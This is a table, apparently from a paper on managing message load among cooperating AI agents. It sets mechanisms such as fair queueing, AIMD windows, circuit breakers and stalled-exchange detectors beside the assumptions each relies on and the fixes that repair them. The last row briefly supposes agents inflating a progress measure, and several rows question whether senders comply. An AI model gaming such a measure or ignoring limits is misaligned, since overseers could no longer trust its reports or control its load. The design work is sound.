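| Hop limits and caps on replies | Units are interchangeable | A generous cap on the total and an exemption for warnings |
| Dropping messages from a full inbox | Units are interchangeable; loss is harmless | Dropping only messages that a later one replaces, or telling the sender |
| Merging similar messages | Loss is harmless | Keeping the originals and leaving warnings unmerged |
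| Fair queueing | Units are interchangeable; there is one bottleneck | One queue per owner, with turns measured in tokens |
| Congestion marks | A lower rate means a lower load; there is one bottleneck; senders comply | A harness that slows the sender automatically |
| AIMD and message windows | Traffic comes from outside; a lower rate means a lower load; there is one bottleneck; senders comply | Rules that lower m, allowances based on tokens and readers, a limit for each resource, and enforcement |
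| Random waiting and reply suppression | Units are interchangeable, at least among matching reports; senders comply | Strict rules for what counts as a match, and delays set by the harness |
| Central limits on running agents or model requests, as in CONCUR and HIVEMIND | A lower rate means a lower load; there is one bottleneck | Separate limits for memory, requests, money and human attention |
| Circuit breakers | Units are interchangeable; loss is harmless | A notice to the sender and a separate route for warnings |
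| Detectors of stalled exchanges | None of the six | A measure of progress that agents cannot easily inflate |
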